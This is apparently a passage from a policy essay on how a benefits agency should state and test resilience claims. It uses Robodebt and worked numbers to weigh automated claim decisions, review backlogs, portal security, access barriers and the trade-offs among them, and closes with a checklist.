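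The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful and unfair. It made 57 recommendations, including that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek a review, that agencies should explain in plain language how such decisions work, and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules.

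The agency kept taking claims and paying benefits throughout those years, so it was resilient if judged by whether it kept running. But its ability to keep issuing debts despite complaints was part of the harm.

People could already appeal while the scheme was running. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency corrected the decisions in those cases and did not challenge the rulings in court, but it kept using the method on other people.

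### Protecting the power to get a decision corrected

If the threshold is that "reviewers correct 95 per cent of wrong decisions that people challenge", the agency can meet it and still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected. Suppose faulty software wrongly cuts the payments of 1,000 people, 400 of them complain, and reviewers correct 380 of those cases. The agency has met its target, but it has corrected only 38 per cent of its mistakes, and 620 people are still underpaid. People who don't complain may be ill, afraid of the agency, or convinced that the computer must be right.

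The threshold should therefore cover people who never complain:

> The review process, including the tribunal outside the agency (S), finds and corrects wrong decisions (F). It corrects at least 90 per cent of them within four weeks, whether or not anyone complains, and the agency recovers no disputed debt in the meantime (q). This holds for current and former claimants, including those who don't use the internet (G), when a faulty rule or AI model produces up to 250 wrong decisions a week (D, m), at any time before the end of 2030 (T).

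To find the silent cases, staff could redo 800 randomly chosen decisions each month from the original documents, without seeing the software's answer. If 2 per cent of decisions are normally wrong, they should find about 16 mistakes. If they find 32, the excess is unlikely to be chance, and the agency should look for a common cause. Once it finds one, it should suspend the rule responsible and reopen every decision that rule has affected.

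The checkers have to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, which becomes harder if they no longer decide claims themselves. They also need good records, because they may be unable to say why the software was wrong if they can't see which data it used. The Australian National Audit Office found deficiencies in data matching and record-keeping when it audited how Services Australia manages clients' privacy.

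### Clearing the backlog with software

Each claim looks reasonable by itself, but the agency may not be able to keep all three. The surge would tempt it to let software decide claims. Suppose the software can handle all 15,000 a week, so no backlog forms, but it wrongly refuses 4 per cent of applicants, compared with 2 per cent when staff decide:

- Staff: 11,000 × 2 per cent = 220 wrong refusals a week
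- Software: 15,000 × 4 per cent = 600 wrong refusals a week

If everyone wrongly refused asks for a review, reviewers who can handle 250 cases a week can keep up with the staff's mistakes. With the software, the review queue grows by 350 cases a week. After *n* weeks, a new case would wait 350*n* ÷ 250 = 1.4*n* weeks, so the wait passes four weeks during week 3. The agency would keep its promise on payment but create a backlog of reviews instead.

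If only half of the people who were wrongly refused asked for a review, the queue would grow by just 50 a week and the agency would look much better. But another 300 people a week would go without money and never appear in the queue.

The correction claim would not be false, because it covers only 250 wrong decisions a week and the software produces 600. An agency can make a claim meaningless by causing a disturbance larger than the one it promised to withstand. The agency should raise *m* to 600 before installing the software, and hire enough reviewers to handle that many wrong decisions.

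But if the existing staff decided every claim, people who apply near the end of the surge would wait almost ten weeks, and some could lose their homes. A compromise is to let the software approve claims but not refuse them. Suppose it approves 6,000 clear cases a week and staff decide the other 9,000. Even if these harder cases take 20 per cent longer, staff can decide 11,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 9,167 a week, which is just enough.

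The software's mistakes would then favour applicants, at taxpayers' expense. The agency might later try to recover that money by sending debt notices, which would repeat some of the problems of Robodebt. It could avoid this by writing off overpayments to people who had answered its questions truthfully.

### Locking down the portal

Security measures can also keep out the people a benefit is for. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, advises boards to accept a greater risk of brief outages in internet-facing services so that staff can repair them quickly (*Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*).

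In October 2026, two critical flaws were made public in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of the world's websites and web applications. Researchers had found them with the help of AI, one team as early as August. Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that several Australian government sites went down or closed for maintenance. Xinhua's *Australian gov't websites affected by PHP vulnerability* (2026) reports that some organisations took their sites offline before a repair was available, and that local media described limits on the tax office's and Health Department's sites. Neither report mentions a benefits portal. If one had closed, somebody with an income report due that night could have missed the deadline and lost a payment. The agency could prevent this cheaply by automatically extending every deadline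 when the portal is down.

Permanent barriers take up more staff time. Suppose the agency requires everyone to log in through a smartphone app, and 6 per cent of the people it pays can't use it because they have no suitable phone, no reliable connection or no accepted identity document. These 24,000 people must report their income by telephone. At 20 minutes each, their calls take 8,000 hours a fortnight, the work of about 114 full-time staff.

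If the agency takes these 114 people from its claims teams, it can decide only 8,150 claims a week, 2,850 fewer than before. A backlog would then grow even with the ordinary 10,000 claims. If it doesn't staff the telephone line, the 24,000 lose access to their money, and the agency misses the calls that could alert it to redirected payments.

A surge makes the conflict worse. Security software may block an address that sends many login attempts, which is a sensible defense against AI agents. But it could also block a library where 40 newly unemployed people share an internet connection.

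### Choosing between the claims

The table names who would gain and who would pay under six options, some of which the agency could combine.

| Option | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides every claim during a surge | Most new applicants, who get their money on time | People it wrongly refuses, especially those who don't complain |
| Software approves clear claims and staff decide the rest | New applicants | Taxpayers, who fund mistaken approvals |
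| The agency keeps a trained reserve of staff | New applicants and people seeking a review | Taxpayers, even if no surge comes |
| Everyone must log in through an app | People whose accounts are harder to break into | The 24,000 who can't use the app |
| People can use the app, the telephone or an office | The same people, and the 24,000 | Taxpayers, and some people whom impostors deceive staff into locking out |
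| The portal closes at once for urgent repairs | People whose payments an intruder might redirect | People with a report due, unless deadlines move |

The cheapest combination is to let software decide every claim and require people to use the app. This puts most of the burden on people who are wrongly refused or can't log in, many of whom have little savings. A fairer combination would be software that can approve claims but not refuse them, a telephone line with its own staff, and deadlines that are extended when the portal closes. This would cost taxpayers more, and telephone staff would need a safe way to check identities now that criminals can clone voices. They could, for example, take income reports by telephone but require an office visit to change bank details.

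The choice also depends on how likely each disturbance is. If a surge seems unlikely, the agency might put off buying the software and spend the money on reviewers, who are useful in any year. It should still decide in advance what it would do in a surge, because by week 8 managers will be looking for whatever clears the backlog fastest.

The minister should hear from people who depend on the payments, including some who have been wrongly refused, and then decide publicly whether a week's delay for 4,000 people is worse than a wrong refusal for 380. The published claims should then state who would face the delays or wrong refusals and who chose the thresholds.

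### A checklist for judging a specification

1. **Function:** Could the organisation keep running while the people it serves were harmed? If so, what part of the claim would show it?
2. **Disturbance:** Does the claim state its form and size, and could the organisation itself cause a larger one?
3. **People:** Who is left out, who pays, and who chose the terms?
4. **Threshold:** Can an outsider calculate when the claim would fail, and would anyone get a warning before then?
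5. **Silence:** How would the organisation learn of a failure if neither the intruder nor the people harmed reported it?
6. **Past cases:** Would the claim have counted the Medicare incident or Robodebt as a success?
7. **Conflicts:** Does the claim depend on staff, money or access that another claim also needs?
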